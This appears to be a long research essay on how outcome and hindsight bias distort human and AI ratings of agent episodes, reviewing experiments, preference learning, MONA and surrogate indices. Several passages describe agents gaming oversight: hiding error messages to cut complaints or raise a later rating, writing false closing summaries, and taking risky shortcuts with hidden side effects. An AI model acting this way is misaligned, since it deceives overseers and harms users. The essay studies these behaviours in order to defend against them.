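*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments with university students. In the first, 20 students read 15 medical cases and rated the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students' average rating of this decision was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, decisions that ended well scored 0.70 points higher. The students knew the 8% figure in both versions, so they learned nothing new about the risk from the man's death.

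The researchers asked the last eight students whether the result should affect their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still rated successes higher. Four of the eight wrongly believed that they had ignored the results.

A later experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, so nobody could suspect the decision-maker of having extra information. Forty students rated choices from −30 to 30. They rated a man who gave up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated a cautious choice about 5 points lower, on average, if the rejected gamble would have paid off. Raters who compare two finished episodes could make both errors, judging each choice by its own outcome and by the outcome of the alternative.

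In the last experiment, 111 students each saw only one version. They imagined another student choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with a red card winning each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery" deck with an unknown mix. In two versions, the other student drew first from the mystery deck and then from the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. Participants still trusted the other student more after two wins, when switching had been the worse decision, than after two losses. After two wins, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the other student choose again and one became less willing. After two losses, three of 29 became more willing and 12 less.

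Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect was large for the doctor's decision (d = 1.10) and for the same decision made by the patient (d = 0.77). It was larger than in the original study, possibly because the students in that study saw both endings and often repeated their earlier answer. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* also found a fairly large effect among 409 people (d = 0.73).

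Most people in the replication thought the outcome should count. The 44 who said it should not still gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 on average) than after a failure (0.96), so telling raters to ignore the outcome probably won't be enough. Neither the original experiment nor the replication included people who rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so it is unclear whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

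### Remembering the result as predictable

The classic experiments on hindsight bias come from Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible endings. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read an ending presented as true, a different one for each group. In all 24 comparisons, people who had read that an ending happened rated it more probable than those who had read only the description, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The estimate for a British victory rose from 34% to 57%.

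A higher estimate isn't necessarily a mistake, since one war can teach people how such wars tend to go. Two further experiments made the error clearer. Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, and their estimates for the reported ending were 9.2 points too high. Another 94 students guessed how uninformed students had answered, and those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who didn't.

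Knowing the ending also changed which details seemed important. One sentence in the description said that British officers had become cautious only after heavy setbacks. Students who had read no ending rated its relevance at 4.28 out of 7 on average, while those who had read that the British won rated it at 5.78. A reviewer who rereads the agent's trace after the billing failure might similarly see the line about the nightly job as an obvious warning, although it was one of 400 steps.

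Later evidence on this design is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues (2021), had 890 participants and found a medium effect (d = 0.60). One of the failed ones, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil. It found no significant difference, and the combined effect was small (d = 0.12). Outcome bias has replicated better than hindsight bias in these tests.

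### When a person uses an algorithm

Outcome bias also appears when people judge someone for relying on an algorithm. In *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), one participant entrusted a risky investment to another, who could decide alone or use an algorithm. The first participant then rewarded or penalized the second, either before or after learning the result. Knowing the result affected these judgements whether the person or the algorithm had made the decision.

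Using a machine can also change who gets the blame. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), an experiment at a German university, some participants were responsible for other people's earnings and could delegate the work to a person or to an artificial agent. The people whose earnings were at stake said how they would reward or punish the choice under each possible outcome. Delegating did not reduce the credit participants got for a good result. They were blamed less for a bad result if the machine had caused it, but not if another person had.

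Both experiments measured how people treat someone who chose to use a machine, not how they rate the machine's own work. A more direct test would show raters identical agent traces and randomly assign each trace a good or bad ending. No published experiment seems to have done this with long episodes.

### Bad luck or missing knowledge

Baron and Hershey accept that results are sometimes fair evidence. If a rater doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result makes it more likely that the decision-maker ignored a warning. People can also use results to learn the odds for similar future decisions.

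In the invoice example, the patient reviewer put the chance of failure at one in twenty. That could mean that every change of this kind carries a 5% risk from something random, such as a server crash. In that case, the reviewer would learn nothing new about the agent's work from a failure. It could also mean that 19 out of 20 old jobs are useless and one is essential. The reviewer would then learn from a failure that this job was essential, which the agent could perhaps have discovered by reading the job's code. A failure would justify a lower rating in the second case but not in the first, even though the forecast was the same in both.

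Developers also have their own reason to use results. They want to know what the agent should do next time, whereas a fair judge has to decide whether it deserves blame. If agents that check old jobs cause fewer failures, then over many episodes ratings based on results will favour checking, even when some individual verdicts are unfair. This works only if the ratings preserve enough information about the results, and simple comparisons often don't.

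### A shortcut that usually works

Suppose a shortcut gains 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1, while a safe course is always worth 0. The shortcut's expected value is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−50) = −4.1.

Raters see how both courses turned out and always pick the one that ended better, so the shortcut wins 90% of comparisons. The reward model's input includes which course the agent took but not the result. Under the choice formula with β = 1, a 90% win rate means the inferred return is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 higher for the shortcut than for the safe course. An agent trained on this reward takes the shortcut every time and loses 4.1 on average. Collecting more comparisons would make the estimated difference more precise but would not correct it.

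Every rater in this example correctly identified the better result. The error arises because a comparison records which result was better but not by how much. If the shortcut lost 5,000 instead of 50 when it failed, it would still win 90% of comparisons. With a loss of 50, the shortcut is worth taking only if it fails less than once in 51 attempts (about 2%). But it wins most comparisons as long as it fails less than half the time, so at any failure rate between 2% and 50%, training favours the shortcut when it isn't worth taking.

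Raters who follow the logistic formula would do somewhat better, because they sometimes pick the safe course even when the shortcut gained 1. But they would still choose the shortcut 66% of the time. They already reject it almost every time it fails, so a larger loss can't make them reject it more often.

Knowing the outcome can also lead raters to undervalue sensible precautions. Suppose that backing up a database leaves the user 1 unit worse off nine times out of ten and 50 units better off the other time. The backup has an expected value of 4.1 units, but it loses 90% of comparisons with doing nothing. In most of those comparisons, raters would see two episodes that ended equally well, but the one with the backup took longer.

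### Luck as hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the learner's data. Differences between raters are one example, and the luck of a particular run can be another. The paper shows that standard preference learning combines choices affected by hidden context according to the *Borda count*, a voting rule. When raters compare every pair of options equally often, this ranks options by their average win rate against the others.

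The difference between this ranking and expected value is easier to see with a third option. Suppose a careful fix always gains 0.5.

| Option | Expected value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −4.1 | 90% |
| Careful fix | 0.5 | 55% |
| Safe course | 0 | 5% |

The careful fix always beats the safe course but beats the shortcut only 10% of the time, so its average win rate is 55%. A learner that ranks options by win rate puts the shortcut first, even though the shortcut has by far the lowest expected value.

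The ranking also depends on which other options the developer includes, even when the shortcut and the careful fix stay the same. If the developer adds eight bad options that each lose 5 every time, the careful fix beats all of them, and its average win rate rises to 91%. The shortcut beats each of them 90% of the time, so its average stays at 90% and it drops to second place.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign to the developer that something missing from the data is affecting the choices. It could reveal that the shortcut sometimes ends badly. But if raters compare only the three options in the table and always pick the better result, they will make the same choices whether a loss is 50 or 1.

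### AI judges that saw the later steps

Luck matters less in tasks where the same action nearly always has the same effect. Seeing the later steps there may help a judge understand what an earlier step was for. Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested this in November with AI judges, not people (*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, 2026). Their main judge was JEV, a commercial model that answers questions with a score instead of text.

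JEV scored whether each of 2,849 actions, from 167 runs of a text game about household chores, had contributed usefully to the goal. At first, JEV saw the record only up to that action. It then also saw the game's immediate response, and finally more and more of what followed. The researchers ranked the actions within each run and measured how far each had moved from its original position. Seeing the immediate response moved actions by 1.95 positions on average, and seeing the whole run moved them by 3.30. The latter is a substantial change, since the runs averaged 17 actions and shuffling 17 actions at random would move each by about 5.6 positions.

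These figures measure movement in any direction, so they can't show whether the new rankings were better. In one encouraging example, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet, but it put the cold mug away first, then took it out, heated it and put it back. Before seeing the later steps, JEV gave 0.79 to putting the cold mug away and 0.20 to opening the microwave. Adding the game's immediate response raised the score for putting the cold mug away to 0.90. With the whole run visible, that score fell to 0.60 and the score for opening the microwave rose to 0.76. The new ranking is clearly better, although 0.60 seems generous for a step that the agent had to undo.

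The wording of the question also mattered. In a test on 462 runs, JEV received each whole run and estimated the chance of success after each action. Its estimates averaged 0.63 for actions that completed part of the task and 0.58 for actions that changed nothing. This resembles hindsight bias, because the ending seems to have influenced the estimate for every step. When JEV was asked instead whether each action had helped, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30.

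Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores to train a small language model on household and online shopping tasks. The table gives the trained model's success rates.

| What JEV saw | Question | Household tasks | Shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores from JEV | – | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Record up to the action | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Record up to the action | Did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
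| Whole run | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole run | Did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

Seeing the whole run made JEV's scores a better training signal when the question was whether the action had helped. When the question was about success, it made them much worse on household tasks and barely changed them on shopping tasks, so the later steps seem to have been a distraction for that question. The gains of four to five points are less certain than they look, because the researchers evaluated each trained model three times but do not report repeating the training.

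The experiment provides little evidence about outcome bias in Baron and Hershey's sense. Testing for that would require the same action to end well in one run and badly in another through luck alone. These environments involve little luck, no run had more than 30 actions, and the ranking test apparently used only successful runs.

### Averaging out the luck

Where luck does matter, developers can still use results if raters score each run by how much it gained or lost. The shortcut's average score then approaches −4.1 as runs accumulate. In any batch of up to 50 runs, one failure outweighs all the gains, so the average is misleading only if no run fails. The chance of this is 35% with 10 runs, 4% with 30 and 0.5% with 50. Raters could even keep choosing whichever course had the better result if they compared batches. Ten runs of the shortcut would beat ten runs of the safe course only 35%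 of the time, compared with 90% for single runs.

Averaging works only if the scale has enough room for large losses. On a five-point scale, raters might give 4 to a small gain, 3 to no change and 1 to a disaster. The shortcut would average 3.7 and the safe course 3, so the shortcut would still score higher no matter how many results the developer collected. The pass-or-fail reward in Bansal and colleagues' produce business had a similar limitation because it did not reflect how much a run had gained or lost.

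Rare failures also require a lot of data to detect. If a fault causes damage once in 1,000 runs, about 90% of batches of 100 runs will contain no damage from it.

Raters can avoid waiting for so many results by judging expected consequences. They would see each option's possible endings with their probabilities and compare the options as a whole. A rater who compares the shortcut's −4.1 with 0 by the choice formula picks the shortcut only 1.6% of the time. Hindsight simulation could support this by showing several possible futures instead of one, but someone has to supply the probabilities.

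Asking raters afterwards what the probabilities had been is unreliable. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events shortly before US President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. For events that they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had given. A developer who wants to know what raters could foresee should therefore record their estimates when they rate, then compare them with how often the failures occurred.

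## What can be done when the consequences cannot be shown?

A developer who records raters' forecasts will eventually learn how often they were wrong, but the agent's next training run may start long before then. Better review screens and rater training help people use the information in front of them, and simulated outcomes help when the simulator has the right facts. When those facts are missing, a developer can interpret ratings more carefully, pay for better ones, ask raters narrower questions, or estimate the eventual outcome from early signs. Each of these methods requires information that ordinary ratings lack, and the source of that information differs by method.

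### Working out what the rater believed

A rater who praises an agent for something it didn't do still reveals what they value. When raters approved of a robot hand that only appeared to be grasping an object, they were approving of grasping. Lang and Forré propose crediting the behaviour the rater believed had happened, so that this approval would teach the robot to grasp.

In this model, the rater scores an episode on the features they believe it has, such as working code, using the same values that determine its true return. A learner given the rater's beliefs can therefore infer those values from the ratings and apply them to what really happened.

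This can correct a mistaken approval, as in the paper's coding example. In a simplified version with invented ratings, two working programs each contain a security hole. The reviewer notices the hole in one program and rates it −8, but misses the hole in the other and rates it 2. A learning algorithm that accounts for the oversight would value working code at 2 and a hole at −10, which makes the second program's value −8 as well. If the algorithm is instead built on the assumption that the reviewer noticed both holes, it has two conflicting ratings for the same features, and a least-squares fit would value both programs at −3.

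If the reviewer never notices a hole in any program, the ratings will be the same whether a hole is worth −10 or 10, so the learner may end up rewarding holes. Raters have to recognize each kind of problem at least some of the time, though they don't have to catch every problem.

A learner can use the method to learn how much reviewers would mind a fault, but it has to find the fault on its own. In the invoice example, the learner would need other cases in which reviewers noticed outdated amounts and objected to them. It would also have to work out that switching off the nightly job leads to outdated amounts.

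For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal activations of a capable AI model. The developer gives one version of the model what the rater saw and fits a weighted sum of its activations to the ratings. The developer then gives another version the full trajectory and applies the same weights to its activations to get a corrected score. For this to work, the first version must have the same blind spots as the rater.

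That is easiest to arrange when the rater's only problem is missing information, because the developer can give the same model the same incomplete trace the rater saw. The only difference from ordinary RLHF is that the reward model is trained on that partial view and applied to full trajectories only afterwards. When the rater also misunderstands things, Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A model may imitate a person's answers while its activations still reflect its own knowledge.

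The paper doesn't test whether a model's activations can represent a reviewer's beliefs accurately enough. The theory requires this representation to be exact and the values to add up linearly. If raters make comparisons instead of giving numerical scores, one of the theory's guarantees no longer holds for typical AI models. Lang and Forré recommend starting with simulated raters whose beliefs the researchers know.

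### Paying for a few thorough judgements

A developer can also pay experts to investigate some episodes properly and use quick ratings for the rest. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured how best to divide a fixed budget between correct labels and cheaper, less reliable ones. They set notional prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a cheap one. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, first with cheap labels from a much smaller model and then with correct ones.

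| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With very little money, buying only cheap labels worked best, because the model needed more examples than the budget could cover at full price. A large budget was best spent on correct labels alone, and a medium one on a mix. At $257, correct labels made up only a tenth of the total but took about half of the money. Once the model had learned most of what it could from cheap labels, a few correct labels helped more than additional cheap ones.

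The price ratio for long agent episodes could be much higher than ten to one. Labelling every step of an *OSWorld-Pro* task took roughly 75 to 300 times as long as the quick verdicts in the third Microsoft study. A higher ratio would favour cheap ratings for longer, provided they contained enough useful information.

Quick ratings of agents may be less informative than the small model's labels in this experiment. That model had trained on 8,000 correct answers, and nothing was trying to mislead it. Human reviewers are more likely to make the same mistake repeatedly, such as approving changes whose faults appear later. Thousands of approvals could teach a reward model that switching off old jobs is harmless, and a few expert judgements would then have to correct that. Mallen and Belrose also tested only classification, whereas an agent in training would find and exploit any errors left in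 the reward model.

The developer also has to decide which episodes the experts should investigate. One method Mallen and Belrose tested is to buy correct labels for the examples the model is least certain about after its first stage of training. At $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, which is within the variation between runs. This method probably wouldn't select the invoice change, because a reward model trained on many similar approvals would be confident about it.

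Random checks would find some of these confident mistakes, but they would take a lot of expert time. If one approved change in 50 has a serious hidden fault, experts would have to investigate about 1,000 changes to find 20 faults, which would take 5,000 hours at five hours per change. They would also have to look beyond the trace, since reading it again slowly would not be enough. For the invoice page, they would have to read the nightly job's code or run a billing correction on a copy of the system.

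### Judging one step at a time

Narrower questions can make a long record easier to judge. *OSWorld-Pro*, by Wang and colleagues, divides 305 desktop tasks into subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task, that the agent must complete in order. Annotators then label each of the agent's steps, 55 on average, for target, feasibility, progress and completion. The dataset took more than 5,000 hours of work.

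Independent annotators agreed closely on these labels, which also reveal problems that do not appear in a single verdict. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions.

An AI judge can do part of this work cheaply. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled all 305 tasks for about $250 and scored nearly as well as people on completion (94.3 compared with 97.6, on a 100-point measure that balances missed labels against false ones). It did much worse on progress (74.7 compared with 94.1) and feasibility (61.9 compared with 91.6). It labelled targeted subgoals infeasible about a third as often as people did, so it would tend to count impossible subgoals as the agent's failures.

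The annotators probably agreed so well partly because the guidelines restrict them to what they can observe. A step counts as progress only if it visibly advances a subgoal. If a step has nothing to do with any subgoal, annotators mark its target as "None" and record no progress. Switching off the nightly job would therefore get the same label as opening and closing the wrong menu, even though only the first leads customers to pay the wrong amounts.

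The guidelines also say that a check generally doesn't count as progress unless it reveals a problem or changes what the agent should do next. Suppose an agent reads the code of an old job and confirms that nothing depends on the job before switching it off. The check was sensible, but it wouldn't count as progress. Wang and colleagues suggest that step labels could later serve as training rewards. If developers used these labels unchanged, agents would have a reason to skip checks that usually find nothing.

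Annotators see the rest of the episode, so they can take later steps into account. For example, if an agent restarts a subgoal with a different method, they mark the subgoal as complete only in the final attempt. But they have no information about what happens after the recording ends.

### Searching the record for evidence

A judge that can search a long record may find the important step without examining every screenshot. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested this on recordings of people using desktop software, with a median length of 121 steps. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out both. The researchers then swapped the instructions within each pair, so each swapped recording shows someone competently completing a slightly different task from the one the judge was given.

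Some AI judges received the whole record at once. Others could open files, search the list of actions and choose which screenshots to view. The table shows their balanced accuracy on the 528 hardest cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes a judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects, so a judge that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

| Judge | Searches the record | Receives it all at once |
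|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.9% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.2% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 70.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 64.6% | 69.5% |

Searching made GPT-5.5 a considerably better judge but made both Qwen models worse. Part of the difference may come from the setup, because judges that received everything at once got shrunken screenshots. Scores also depended on the search software. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% with one program and 51.2% with another. These models all date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

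When searching, GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per recording, at a cost of about $0.40. Each human recording took about three hours to review, so an AI search is far cheaper. But the judges needed evidence from the middle of the record. In a test on part of the data, a judge given the instruction and only the final screenshot scored 49%, no better than guessing. Final screenshots were much more useful for the phone tasks in the study by Wang, Gu and colleagues, where the last screen usually showed whether the agent had succeeded.

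Side effects were the hardest mistakes to identify. The person followed the instruction but also did something harmful that wasn't part of it, such as publishing a changelog. GPT-5.5 rejected the recording and correctly named the problem as a side effect in 24% of cases, and the other judges that searched did so in at most about 12%. The judges may have rejected some of the remaining recordings for the wrong reason. The invoice agent made this type of mistake when it sped up the page but also switched off a job that nobody had mentioned. A judge that searches for evidence of a faster page has no particular reason to look for that step.

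Lù and colleagues did not measure how often independent reviewers agree, so it is hard to say how far these judges are from human performance. People seem to have found the judgements difficult too. The annotators made 850 recordings intended to satisfy their instructions, but 462 went to arbitration, and the researchers dropped 327 because they could not resolve the reviewers' concerns. The final benchmark therefore leaves out many cases on which people might have disagreed.

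### Rewarding promising actions

Another option is to ask for forecasts directly and train on nothing beyond the current step. *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, has an overseer estimate how much each action improves the agent's future prospects. "Myopic" refers here to the training, not to the rater, who is supposed to look ahead. Ordinary reinforcement learning (with γ = 1) credits an action with all the rewards that follow it:

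credit for step t = r(t) + r(t+1) + r(t+2) + …

MONA credits the action only with its immediate reward and the overseer's approval:

credit for step t = r(t) + approval(t).

Suppose a coding agent turns off error messages at step 10. As a result, nobody notices when an installation fails at step 50, and the final rating is 5 points higher than it would have been. Ordinary training passes those 5 points back to step 10, so the agent learns to turn off error messages. Under MONA, the reward for step 10 depends only on the overseer's judgment of turning off error messages. If the overseer sees no good reason for it and gives it −1, the agent learns not to do it, even if the overseer never realizes how it would have raised the rating.

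MONA prevents later rewards from affecting how earlier steps are trained. This removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes early steps that set up an undeserved reward later. In the main experiments in the *MONA* paper, ordinary training and MONA used the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier steps. MONA reduced this kind of reward hacking. An agent can still cheat within a single step, for example by writing a false closing summary that the overseer believes. *MONA* describes this as the easier problem to address, which is plausible because the overseer has only one action to examine.

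In principle, MONA need not make the agent perform worse. If the overseer's forecasts are exact, approval equals the change in V*, the best achievable return from each state. If the environment is also predictable, the credit for a step equals its advantage, as Knox and colleagues define it, and an agent that always picks the highest-scoring action behaves optimally.

When the overseer's forecasts are inexact, the agent loses the chance to learn from results the overseer didn't expect. In Bansal and colleagues' wholesale business, for example, an overseer who doesn't know how restaurants react to short deliveries might give low ratings to the expensive emergency purchases that prevent them. With ordinary training, the agent could learn the benefit of these purchases from later profits, but MONA would keep discouraging them until the overseer changed their mind.

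The patient reviewer of the invoice page would do no better as an overseer. They value the agent's change slightly more than the duller fix, so MONA would train the agent to make the change. Even if the billing failure occurred within the same training episode, MONA would not lower the reward for the step that caused it. The overseer would have to notice the connection and rate similar steps differently in future. Rating every action also takes a lot of work, although a developer can reduce it by grouping small steps together or using an AI overseer.

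### Predicting the late result from early measurements

Companies often have to choose between two versions of a product before they know its long-term effects. Athey and colleagues proposed the *surrogate index* for this purpose in 2019. It uses past cases, in which both the early measurements and the late result are known, to predict the late result in new cases. As *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets it out, the index is

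μ(S, X) = the average of Y among past cases with the same S and X.

Y is the late outcome, S is the set of early measurements, and X is what was known beforehand, such as the type of software. To compare two agents, a company would randomly assign tasks to them, collect the early measurements, and compare each agent's average index.

Suppose that in the company's past records, 10% of code changes that drew a complaint in their first week caused a serious fault within a year, compared with 2% of those that drew none. Half of the old agent's changes draw a complaint, so the index predicts that 6% of all its changes will cause a fault. If a tenth of a new agent's changes draw a complaint, the index predicts 2.8%. The company gets this estimate after a week instead of a year.

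The estimate depends on three assumptions. The first is that the company's comparison of the agents is fair, which random assignment ensures. The second, *comparability*, is that the early measurements predict the late outcome in the same way in the new cases as in the past ones. The third and most important, *surrogacy*, is that once the early measurements are known, knowing which agent did the work would not improve the prediction.

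Surrogacy fails in the invoice example if the company measures only test results, page speed and early complaints. An agent that switches off old jobs and one that leaves them running could have identical figures in the first week but very different ones after the billing correction. The company could fix this by also counting scheduled jobs that have stopped producing output, but only if someone thinks to do so. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that surrogacy becomes easier to defend as the index includes more early measurements, because together they capture more of the long-term effect.

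Hidden causes can distort the index even when the early measurements capture the whole effect. For example, careful teams may write clear code and monitor it closely after release. Clear code would then seem, in past records, to prevent more faults than it does, and an agent that writes clear code for a careless team would get too much credit. Such errors can be large enough to reverse the conclusion, as when short-term engagement with a product rises but long-term retention falls. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*.

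The method can work well when its assumptions are roughly right. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index's estimates with estimates based on the revenue a company actually earned over 18 months. After the first month of data, the two were indistinguishable. Targeting customers to maximize revenue over one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice, so it mattered that a model used the early figures to predict later ones.

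In practice, people often skip that model. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies run experiments, found that practitioners also use the term "surrogate index" for any calculation that turns short-term effects into a long-term estimate. The simplest version treats the short-term effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as the long-term effect. A company that did this with user ratings would be assuming that users will still like next year what they like this week, and the GPT-4o update is a reason to doubt that.

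The index is much more likely to fail when an agent is trained to maximize it than when it is used to compare two finished agents. In the complaints example, an agent could hide error messages so that only 10% of its changes draw complaints in the first week. The index would still predict serious faults in 2.8% of its changes. But complaints are now rare because users can't see what is wrong, and perhaps 8% of the changes without complaints go on to cause a serious fault. With 10% for the changes that do draw complaints, the true rate is 8.2%, which is worse than the old agent's 6%. Surrogacy and comparability both fail here because the training has changed what an absence of complaints means.

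A developer can correct the index by following some of the current agent's work until the late outcomes are known and then refitting the index to them, much as Lin and colleagues kept correcting their predictor with real experiments. But the agent changes in the meantime. Cursor has released new versions of its coding agent as often as every five hours. At that pace, an outcome that takes 30 days to appear would come from an agent 144 versions out of date.
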